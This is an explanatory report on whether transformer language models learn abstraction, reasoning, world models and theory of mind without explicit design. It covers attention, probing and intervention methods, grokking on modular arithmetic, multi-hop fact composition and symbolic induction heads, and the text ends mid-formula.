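# Whether transformers learn abstraction, reasoning, world models and theory of mind from training alone, and how far this was foreseen

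## The question, and what the four abilities mean

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, through layers of a mechanism called attention. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are transformers. Their developers train them mostly to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and nobody writes rules of grammar, arithmetic or geography into them. Many researchers nevertheless report that trained transformers apply abstract rules to unfamiliar material, reach conclusions in steps, hold an internal model of a situation and track what characters in a story believe. Sceptics reply that the networks recombine patterns from their training data, and that a network can score well on a reasoning test without reasoning.

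The debate is about what the networks learn from training and how far anyone foresaw it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the first question is hard because of how people build these systems: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

### How a transformer works, and how training shapes it

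*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and tested it mainly on machine translation. Many translation systems of the time were recurrent, meaning they worked through a sentence word by word and updated a running summary after each word. A fixed-size summary loses detail over a long text, and working word by word prevents a computer from handling all the words in parallel. The transformer drops the running summary and lets each position in the text draw directly on other positions.

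Software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives an example in which a common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each number into a vector, a long list of values, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has twelve layers. The values the network computes along the way are called its activations.

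Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the position's existing vector. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe this running total as a shared memory from which every later layer can read what earlier layers wrote.

Attention itself is a weighted average. From the vector at each position the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions available to it, turns the matches into weights, and mixes the values in those proportions:

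Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all positions, d is the length of a key, and softmax converts any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that training becomes unstable. A unit that performs this operation is called an attention head, and each layer runs many heads in parallel. One head might use "baseball" to update the vector for a later "bat", so that the vector loses its association with animals. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later has "Aunt" again, another head might find what followed the first "Aunt" and copy "Sally" forward.

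After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training works on these probabilities. Take the sentence "The boy ate the apple". A mask hides "apple" while the network computes its prediction from "The boy ate the", and the training program then checks how much probability "apple" received. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the objective as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise. With a minus sign in front it becomes a loss to minimise:

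L = −Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the network can draw on, and Θ is the network's adjustable parameters. If "apple" received a probability of 0.1, the loss at that position is 2.30, using natural logarithms. If adjusting Θ raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. Training repeats such adjustments over as many as trillions of tokens and produces a base model. No person has to label anything, because the text already contains the correct next token.

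Developers often apply reinforcement learning (RL) to a base model afterwards. Next-token prediction compares each guess with a token that somebody wrote, whereas RL rewards a whole attempt at a task and makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. The reward can come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the result. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a version in which a correct answer receives +1 and a wrong one −1. A common method samples several answers to the same problem and favours those that did better than the rest. RL requires a way to recognise a good answer but no worked solution to imitate, so it can reinforce a route to the answer that no training text spelled out, provided that the model sometimes finds it.

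### Four abilities and their look-alikes

Abstraction means representing what different cases share, so that a rule carries over to items never seen with it. A child who hears the invented word "blick" and then says "two blicks" has formed a plural she cannot have heard. Another child might have memorised the plurals of five hundred nouns without learning the rule. Both children would do equally well on those nouns, so telling them apart requires a new word such as "blick".

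In language models the difference can be one of degree. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a test by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable English sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. The rule was the same in both cases, so a system that applied only the rule should have scored equally well on both. Later models that write out their reasoning do much better on such tasks, though the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy.

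Reasoning means reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps, each of which depends on the ones before. For example, a traveller who has to catch the 8:15 train subtracts the walk to the station, then the time it takes to buy a ticket, and leaves at 7:40. Her neighbour catches the same train by leaving at 7:40 out of habit. If the timetable changes, she can work out a new time to leave, but he may miss the train by leaving at his usual time.

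A correct answer to a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas leaves the same ambiguity about how the model reached it. The model could have gone from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or "Dallas" and "Austin" could have appeared together in its training data often enough for it to skip Texas. Keller and Eisenmann cite an analysis by Ameisen and colleagues, who found the intermediate step "Texas" inside Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

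A world model is an internal representation of the state of some domain and of how that state changes, which the system uses to produce its outputs. For example, a visitor who has memorised a list of turns can get across a town as reliably as someone who knows its layout, but if a street on the route is closed, only the person who knows the layout can find a way round. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of all sequences of moves, and that it would be unhelpful to say the table contains a model of the game.

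Their own definition is exact enough to test. Imagine a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera, and call the state of the living room w and the camera image α(w). The first part of the robot's network, f₁, turns the image into activations. The activations contain a world model if some function g recovers a simplified floor plan from them:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ is the function that reduces the real room to the plan. Both g and φ have to be simple. Without that condition g could do all the work itself, and any network that preserved the camera image would qualify.

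Researchers disagree about how much a world model must contain. Li and colleagues require only a representation of the current state. The survey *World Models* (2026) also requires the model to predict how the environment evolves and how that depends on an agent's actions. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak sense, in which one can read the state of the world from the activations, from a strong sense, in which the representation is also coherent, helps produce the output and supports generalisation to new situations. Much of the dispute over language models comes from people answering evidence for the weak sense with objections about the strong one.

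Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and knowledge to others and use these to predict what they will do. In a well-known test story, Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, someone moves it to the green one. Most children of about six say that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, because he believes the chocolate is still there. The rule "people look where they last put a thing" gives the same answer without referring to belief. But if the cupboards have glass doors, Maxi can see the chocolate in the green one and should look there, while the rule still predicts that he will look in the blue one.

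### Three meanings of "automatically"

The claim that transformers pick up such abilities automatically can mean that no part of the architecture is designed for the ability, that the training objective does not specify it, or that the training data contain no examples of it. A system can meet one of these conditions but not another.

Architecture is the easiest criterion to check. *World Models* describes an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which the designer gave the controller an extra module, the world model, and trained it to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The module learned from experience, without worked descriptions of the environment, so the system does well on the data criterion. But it fails on architecture because the designer decided in advance that there would be a world model and where it would sit. A standard transformer has no such module,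 though its attention mechanism, a general way of moving information around, may make some solutions easier to learn than others.

An ordinary network trained on reviews that people have labelled positive or negative has no component reserved for sentiment, but its objective is to predict sentiment, so Li and colleagues see nothing of interest in finding sentiment among its activations. They contrast it with a 2017 network, older in design than the transformer, that Radford and colleagues trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single unit in that network tracked whether the review was favourable. Li and colleagues reserve the word "emergent" for cases like this, where the representation cannot be computed by a simple function of the network's output. Reinforcement learning on mathematics falls in between, because the reward depends on the correct answer but doesn't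 specify the steps.

Some critics argue that next-token prediction is too simple a task to produce anything sophisticated. Keller and Eisenmann reply that evolution also selects for little more than survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. The analogy rebuts the critics' argument, but it doesn't show what any particular network has learned.

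Language models are weakest on the data criterion. A transformer has no belief-tracking component and its objective does not refer to beliefs, but its training texts are full of people who act on false beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues point to Little Red Riding Hood, whose plot depends on the girl not knowing that the wolf has taken her grandmother's place. A model that answers a question about Maxi has trained on thousands of such examples. By contrast, the records used to train a transformer on the board game Othello list moves and never show a board.

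Data can also contain a structure without demonstrating its use. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map of the world, because writers mention neighbouring places together. Li and colleagues therefore call a representation "learned" only if no comparably simple function of the input would produce it. They think more work is needed before the city coordinates that researchers have extracted from language models can be called learned.

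### What counts as evidence

Behaviour on new cases is the easiest evidence to obtain. Researchers can test any system this way, even one whose internals a company keeps secret, and compare its scores with those of people. Success on cases that differ from the training data in the right respect rules out particular look-alikes. For example, a correct answer about glass cupboards is evidence against the rule of the last hiding place. But success cannot rule out every look-alike, and the test itself may have been in the model's training data. Failure is also ambiguous. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a base model may be unable to answer in the required format while still giving the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

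A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. To test for Maxi's belief, a researcher runs the model on many stories of this type, records the activations at one layer, and labels each recording with what the character believes. The researcher then trains the probe on some of the recordings and holds back the rest for testing. A linear probe, the most common type, computes a weighted sum of the activations and classifies them by whether the sum exceeds a threshold. If the probe also classifies the held-back recordings correctly, the activations contain enough information to decode the belief.

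That result is weaker than it sounds, because the probe may be responding to something that merely accompanies the property in question. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that identifies the grammatical category of words with 85% accuracy, though the activations may encode only which word it is. A complicated probe may also compute the answer itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports the concern that such a probe picks up features the network does not use. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can "discover" a chosen mechanism even in a network with random parameters. They recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations.

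A linear probe can read information perfectly from a model's internal state even if the model doesn't use that information to choose its answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. The correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the model's last internal state is exactly Z. The model then gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, which is −2 or −1. Z can still be recovered from the second score, but the first is always higher, so the model always answers 0. A probe on the internal state would be right every time, while the model would be right half the time.

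Researchers do not always respect this gap. Keller and Eisenmann describe a linear classifier that Bürger and colleagues trained on the activations of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, to distinguish true statements from false ones, which it did with 94% accuracy. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that the model determines the truth of a statement in its early to middle layers, even where it later produces a falsehood. The probe shows only that truth can be decoded from those layers, by the standards of Barez and colleagues. A probe's failure also doesn't show that the information is absent, because the network may store it in a form too complicated for the probe to decode.

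Interventions test for use. One method deletes what the probe found. If h is the vector of activations and w the direction that the probe relies on, the researcher replaces h with

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which removes the component of h along w, and then lets the model carry on. If its performance drops sharply, the deleted information probably contributed to it. If nothing changes, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere, and an imprecise deletion can damage unrelated information and mislead in the other direction. Another method, activation patching, transplants the relevant component from one run of the model into another. If the component for "Maxi believes blue" goes into a run on a story where he believes green, and the answer switches to blue, then the model uses that component for its answer.

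Radford and colleagues intervened on their network for Amazon reviews by fixing the value of its sentiment unit. The network wrote favourable text when they held the unit at one and unfavourable text when they held it at zero. The unit therefore affects the output, but it determines only the tone, while the rest of the network determines most of the wording. A successful intervention typically supports a claim about only one variable and one aspect of behaviour. Such experiments also require access to a model's parameters, so most of them have been done on small models and narrow tasks.

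### What would make a result surprising

Writers on language models often call results surprising. Keller and Eisenmann find it surprising that next-token prediction produced models able to solve a vast range of tasks, but they name nobody who had expected otherwise. An outcome is surprising relative to an expectation that somebody stated beforehand, so anyone who calls a result surprising has to say who expected otherwise, what they claimed and when. Later recollections don't count, and neither does silence, because a researcher who never considered whether a transformer would track a game board did not predict that it would fail.

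According to van Duijn and colleagues, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, held in 2022 that language models which generate text token by token lack world models in principle. This is a usable example because the claim has an author and a date, and a result could contradict it. Which result would contradict it depends on the definition of a world model. If a probe can decode a board state from a model, that refutes the claim that such models lack world models in the weak sense, but not the claim that they lack them in the strong sense. Where forecasters gave probabilities, one can also measure the surprise in bits.

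The cases begin with abstraction, in small transformers that go from memorising answers to computing them and in a language model that applies a rule to new words. The next case, the ARC grid puzzles, also involves reasoning. The cases on world models cover Othello, then street maps and planetary orbits. A second case on reasoning follows, about steps that models learned from rewards. The last two cases cover theory of mind, first through false-belief tests and then through the activations that track what characters believe. The report then covers the arguments and forecasts that people made in advance.

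## How small transformers move from memorising to computing

On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 = 3, because the count starts again after 12. This is called addition modulo 12, and addition modulo 113 works the same way on a clock with 113 hours. The task is useful for studying abstraction because the full table of sums is small. Researchers can train a transformer on part of the table and test it on the rest. A network that has only memorised its training sums cannot reliably answer the others.

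### Late success on unseen sums

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters on tables of this kind. They gave each number an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 follows 7. In their best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97 and the network trained on half of the table. It answered that half almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps, each a single adjustment of the parameters. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

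The delay before networks generalised depended on how much of the table they saw. When networks trained on 25–30% of a table of permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects, cutting the training data by 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With larger shares of a table, accuracy on the training and test entries tended to rise together. The networks failed to generalise on some rules. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised their training examples within the time allowed, even when they had 95% of the table.

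### A network that adds by rotation

High accuracy on unseen sums doesn't show how a network computes the answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer with four attention heads does addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, a penalty that shrinks parameters towards zero unless large values help fit the training examples. The network soon answered all the training sums correctly, but its accuracy on the test sums stayed low for around 10,000 passes through the training data, then climbed to nearly 100%.

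The trained network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by adding angles. Its first stage turns each input number a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle. Here w is the angle between one number and the next, equal to 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The attention layer and the feed-forward layer then combine the two inputs a and b in the way two school identities prescribe:

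cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of the sum. The output stage scores every candidate answer c by how close it lies to that point:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle in the brackets is then zero or a whole number of turns.

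On the 12-hour clock w is 30°. To add 8 and 7, start with 8 at 240°, where the cosine is −0.5 and the sine −0.866. The number 7 lies at 210°, where the cosine is −0.866 and the sine −0.5. The identities give

cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0

sin(w(a + b)) = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is where 3 lies. Candidate 3 therefore scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.866, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

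The right answer beats its neighbours by only 0.13, and on a dial with 113 positions the neighbours would score 0.998. The network widens the gap by using several circles with different spacings and adding up the scores. Suppose the clock had a second circle on which consecutive numbers are 150° apart. The right answer, 3, again scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.866, so their totals fall to 0. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 1 and 5, each with a total of 1, against 2 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

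They tested this account by intervening on the network, and found that it does use the circular code for its answers. When they kept only the components of the output scores that belonged to the five circles, the loss fell by 70%, so the parts they deleted had been slightly harmful noise. When they instead removed those components from the feed-forward activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

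Knowing the algorithm also let them track its development. At each stage of training they measured the loss with only the five circles left in the output, and again with the circles removed. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised and made no use of the circles. Between 1,400 and 9,400 it came to rely on them, even for sums it had already memorised, while its ordinary test loss stayed flat. The sudden jump in test accuracy therefore came after the circular method had been developing for thousands of passes. The test loss dropped only between 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. Weight decay penalises large parameters, and storing thousands of separate sums takes larger parameters than the circular method, so it favours that method once it works.

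This is a strong case by the three criteria for "automatically". The architecture has no component for angles, the training objective scores only the final answer, and the data contain sums but no geometry. The abstraction is narrow, though. It works for pairs of numbers that were not in the training data, but the network has no symbol for 114 and cannot add with a different modulus.

### Other networks, other procedures

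Nanda and colleagues found much the same algorithm in networks with more layers and other prime moduli. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named it Clock and showed that a small change to the network can lead to a different algorithm, which they called Pizza. They worked modulo 59 and fixed the attention weights of some networks so that every position received equal weight. These networks also placed the numbers on circles, but they averaged the two points instead of adding their angles.

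On a 12-hour clock, 8 and 7 add up to 3, and the point midway between them lies in the direction of 225°. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on this line through the centre, and each other sum has its own line. A network can therefore identify the sum by finding which line, or which thin pair of pizza slices around a line, contains the midpoint.

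The procedure fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, because their midpoint is always the centre. 3 and 9 add up to 12, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

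Which procedure a network learned depended on the relative capacity of its attention and feed-forward layers. Clock multiplies the codes of the two numbers, which attention makes possible, whereas Pizza needs only absolute values, which feed-forward layers compute easily. As Zhong and colleagues moved from fixed to fully learned attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched closer to fully learned attention. Many networks learned neither procedure. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for a circular code. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

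In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reply that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one strategy. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Similarly, they argue, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that all the circles support. By their theory, the number of circles should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain feed-forward networks. Largely the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of learned circuits in *On the geometry and topology of representations*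 and concluded that networks with fixed and with learned attention use geometrically equivalent representations.

The disagreement is partly about how finely to describe an algorithm. Two programs can share a strategy and still make different errors, as Clock and Pizza do when a researcher removes all but one of their circles. The disagreement matters little to whether the network memorises or computes, because under either description it applies a procedure to sums it has never seen. It matters more for prediction, because someone who knew the task and the training data could not have said which procedure a given network would learn.

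### Two facts in one pass

Modular addition involves a single rule and no knowledge of the world. Answering a question such as "Where was the singer of this song born?" requires two stored facts, the first of which identifies the person whose birthplace is needed. Suppose a model has learned from separate texts that Ana sings the song and that Ana was born in Porto. To answer "Porto" immediately, it has to identify Ana in its activations and look up her birthplace in one pass through its layers. Researchers call Ana the bridge entity. Writing out the intermediate step makes the task easier because Ana's name then appears in the text.

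In *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on an artificial world of such facts. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same design with 2,000 invented entities, 200 kinds of relation and 20 facts about each entity, or 40,000 facts in total. They trained the network on each fact individually and on two-step questions built from only 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared in training only as individual facts.

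This design allows two tests. The first involves new combinations of facts that have already appeared in other two-step questions. Transformers pass it, but Wang and colleagues found that they do so only after grokking, according to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Grokking came sooner when the training data contained more two-step examples per single fact. The second test involves facts that the network has learned but never had to use in a two-step question, and a standard transformer fails it.

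Wang and colleagues traced the failure to where the network stores its facts. According to the summary of their analysis in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026), the lower layers get from the song to its singer, Ana, and the upper layers get from Ana to her birthplace, Porto. The upper layers have their own parameters and cannot retrieve facts stored in the lower ones, so they need a second copy of the birthplace. Training creates that copy only for facts that have served as the second step of some question. A later study by Ye and colleagues fits this explanation, since their networks succeeded when the fact linking song and singer was new to two-step questions but failed when the fact linking singer and birthplace was. Wang and colleagues also studied questions that require a model to compare stored facts instead of chaining them. Venuto and Venuto report that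 transformers relying on facts in their parameters succeeded on a complex task of this kind, while chain-of-thought approaches struggled.

If missing copies are the problem, letting the network use the same layers twice should solve it, because the second step can then use the same lookup as the first. Wang and colleagues reported that sharing parameters between layers in this way does let the network combine new facts. In such networks, He and colleagues found that training accuracy levelled off after about 100,000 steps. The correct bridge entity then began to appear in the middle layers for facts the network had never combined, but the final answers became reliable only after a million steps.

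He and colleagues doubt that grokking taught these networks to reason. They trained another network on two-step examples that used every fact in both the first and second steps, and it learned the same route through the bridge entity within 300,000 training steps, with no long delay. They think the route forms early and grokking connects more of the memorised facts to it. When they taught the trained networks 2,000 new facts, the networks could often use a new fact for the first step but failed when the second step needed one, even with the right bridge entity in place. One training mixture produced a network with the usual late rise in accuracy but no bridge entity in its middle layers, so a learning curve that looks like grokking is poor evidence of two-step reasoning.

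Venuto and Venuto closed the gap in a standard transformer, without sharing parameters, by adding a second copy of each single fact, with a placeholder that moved it to the position where the second step of a question would use it. Accuracy on questions combining facts that had never been combined in training rose from near zero to perfect. The change worked fully only when they applied it to all the facts and kept the two-step examples. The failure that Wang and colleagues found therefore depends on how the training data present facts, as well as on the architecture.

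A model can answer a two-step question correctly by using a shortcut. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) added training examples in which the model only had to repeat the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that connects the two steps. Models then answered two-step questions without having trained on any. But even a one-layer network with fixed, equal attention could do this, and they found that it had linked the starting entity, such as a song, directly to the final answer, such as a birthplace. Accuracy fell when each starting entity had more possible two-step questions. In the simplest version, a test of behaviour alone would have counted this shortcut as reasoning.

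### Language models and facts they learned separately

Experiments with artificial symbols leave open whether ordinary language makes the task easier. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each person a friend, an enemy and details such as a birthday, university and employer. They trained language models from scratch on all the biographies. For only one of two groups of people, they added texts that combine two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend.

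Without the added texts, the models correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions and about 1% of two-step questions. With the best mixture of added texts, two-step accuracy rose to 76% for people in the exposed group whom the researchers had left out of the final question-and-answer training. It stayed at 1% for the unexposed group, though the same model correctly answered 82% of single-fact questions about those people. Texts that always named the intermediate friend did not help on their own. The models failed on three-step questions about people in both groups.

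Karmim and colleagues conclude that models need exposure to combined facts, and that they learn associations about particular people instead of a reusable way of combining facts. Venuto and Venuto's result counts against the general claim that such exposure is necessary, since their network combined facts it had never seen combined. However, they used a small world of bare symbols, and nobody has shown that rearranging facts works as well in prose. Karmim and colleagues tested models of up to 774 million parameters, but tested the added texts only on the smallest. They also leave open whether real documents, which often mention related facts close together, provide the exposure that their biographies lacked.

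The training objective may matter too. In most of the artificial worlds, researchers train the network only on the answer, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared the two objectives. Under either one, a standard transformer and two networks that run their layers twice correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions with a new bridge entity. These networks also scored below 32% on familiar bridge entities, so the result is weak evidence of a particular difficulty with new ones. Zhang and Chen then built networks that pass the bridge entity to the second run of the layers in the same form as an input word. Two of the three designs answered the questions almost perfectly when trained on answers alone. Under next-token training, the better of the two designs that learned the task peaked at 78% on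 average and then declined with further training, though it could still recall both facts.

Researchers have also looked for the intermediate step inside large models trained on ordinary text. The "Texas" step in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one example, and Pan and colleagues describe several other studies. In one of these, Biran and colleagues found that early layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it, and they suspected that many errors occur because the bridge entity is identified too late. In an intervention called back-patching, they took activations from a later layer, put them back into an earlier one and ran the model on from there, so that the layers in between could use the bridge entity. This produced the right answer for up to 66% of the questions the model had previously failed, so in those cases the model already contained the missing fact, but the order of its layers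 had kept it from being used.

Other work shows that large models often skip the intermediate step. Pan and colleagues report a study by Yang and colleagues in which models represented the bridge entity, the intermediate answer, for some questions and bypassed it for others. Performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers excluded direct associations between subject and answer. Lin and colleagues likewise found that correct two-step answers in fine-tuned mainstream models coincided with a direct link from subject to answer. They also cite work by Liu and colleagues, who could sometimes decode the final answer at an earlier layer than the bridge entity. This is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence of steps. A large model probably uses both routes, so tracing an intermediate step for one question doesn't establish how the model answers another.

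Making models larger has helped unevenly. According to Venuto and Venuto, Yang and colleagues found stronger signs of the bridge entity in larger models but little improvement in the second step. Karmim and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that found the gap in the Claude, Gemini and Mistral models of the time. Depth also limits models, because each step uses some of a fixed number of layers. Pan and colleagues describe a small transformer that found paths through a tree by climbing one level per layer. They also describe a result by Yao and colleagues that the data needed to learn to reason without writing out the steps grows exponentially with the number of steps.

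### Is grokking confined to toy tasks?

A sceptic can object that grokking appears on tiny tables under strong weight decay, conditions unlike those in which language models are trained. Nanda and colleagues concede part of this, reporting that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, meaning measures that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. But a network trained by Power and colleagues grokked division modulo 97 without weight decay, so an explicit penalty is not always necessary. In their comparison, weight decay still more than halved the amount of data needed relative to most alternatives. Nanda and colleagues mention a proposal by Thilak and colleagues that instabilities in training can act as a hidden form of regularisation, which would explain how grokking occurs without a penalty.

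The delay before a network generalises is also easy to create and remove. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. They attribute it to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the parameters. Their results extend grokking beyond arithmetic, but inducing the delay deliberately doesn't show that it occurs in ordinary training. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in linear regression and other simple statistical methods, so late generalisation isn't specific to transformers or a sign of anything like insight.

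The sceptic is largely right about the delay, but the objection does not apply to the procedure the networks learned. With enough data, Nanda and colleagues' networks improved on training and test sums at the same time, and they learned broadly the same algorithm from different shares of the table. Pan and colleagues cite a report by Li and colleagues that large language models move from memorising to generalising at different times for different kinds of data, so an overall loss curve could hide many such transitions.

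For two-step facts, what ordinary text contains is a more serious obstacle than regularisation. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which Abramov and colleagues found that natural text collections often contain too few connected facts to trigger the transition, and that adding artificial two-step facts can make up the shortage. A model trained on natural text could therefore learn to combine facts that writers often connect, yet fail to combine facts it has learned equally well that appeared only separately in its training text.

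## How a language model applies an abstract rule to new words

Suppose a language model reads two lines of word fragments, "iac ^ ilege ^ iac" and "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest", and then an unfinished one, "ks ^ ixe ^". The next fragment should be "ks", because in both complete lines the third item repeats the first. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave such problems to Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Some problems followed this A-B-A pattern, and others followed A-B-B, where the third item repeats the second. After two examples, the model gave the right answer 95% of the time. Llama had to pick up the rule from those two examples, with no change to its parameters, unlike the networks that learned modular addition, which were trained only on that task.

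A model cannot solve these problems from word statistics alone. The researchers drew the fragments at random from the model's vocabulary, so ordinary text gives no reason to expect "ks" after "ixe", and the lines of a problem share no fragments. A model that had learned only that the last fragment repeats one of the other two would be right about half the time, if both patterns were equally common. To do better, it has to work out which fragment repeats in the examples and apply that pattern to new fragments. Gary Marcus and colleagues used the same kind of pattern in a 1999 study of rule learning in seven-month-old infants to argue that human thought involves processing symbols.

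### Copying by literal match

The simplest mechanism for continuing a pattern is the induction head, described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022). If "Aunt Sally" has appeared in a text, this attention head supplies "Sally" after a second "Aunt". A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "Sally" carries the information that "Aunt" preceded it. The induction head uses this record to locate "Sally" when the second "Aunt" appears. The mechanism does not depend on what the words mean, so it also works on repeated sequences of random tokens. According to Sawant and Krejčí, induction heads appear suddenly during training, together with a sharp drop in the model's errors.

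Literal matching fails on the three lines above. The last token the model reads is the separator "^", which has already occurred five times, followed in turn by "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe". The right answer, "ks", has never followed a separator. The model needs a mechanism that matches items by their role in the line.

### From words to roles and back

Yang and colleagues found evidence for a three-stage procedure. In the early layers, what they call symbol abstraction heads compare the third item of each complete line with the items before it. At the second "iac", the query matches the key of the first "iac". An ordinary copying head would then copy the word, but in a symbol abstraction head the value mostly contains the matched item's position in its line, which here is "first". The head therefore produces the same label, the variable A, for "iac" in one line and "ptest" in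 the other. In an A-B-B line, the third item would match the second, and the label would be B.

In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads operate at the final separator, where the model has to produce its answer. They attend to the third items of the two complete lines. Both items have the label A, so the heads predict another A, which determines the role of the answer but not yet the word.

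Retrieval heads in later layers find the item that goes with A in the unfinished line, which is "ks", and copy it to the output. This works only if the model has already linked "ks" to A. Yang and colleagues assume that it does so by adding a shared tag to the vectors of items that belong together, a mechanism Feng and Steinhardt had described earlier in language models.

On this task A means little more than "first in its line", so this is a modest kind of symbol processing. But the label resembles a variable in algebra or programming in that it stays the same whatever word fills the role, and the model uses it to look up a word stored elsewhere.

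### Swapping the rule inside the model

To test the account, Yang and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of problems with the same words and the same answer but different rules. The partner of the example above, "ilege ^ iac ^ iac", "yi ^ ptest ^ ptest", "ixe ^ ks ^", follows A-B-B, and its answer is also "ks". In both problems the complete lines end in "iac" and "ptest", but these words play role A in the first problem and role B in the second. The researchers took a head's output at those words in the A-B-B problem and put it into the run on the A-B-A problem. If the output contains only the word, the model's answer should not change. If it contains the role, the model should shift towards "ixe", the answer the A-B-A problem would have under the A-B-B rule.

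They measured the shift with the score

s = (f(c*)[ixe] − f(c*)[ks]) − (f(c)[ixe] − f(c)[ks])

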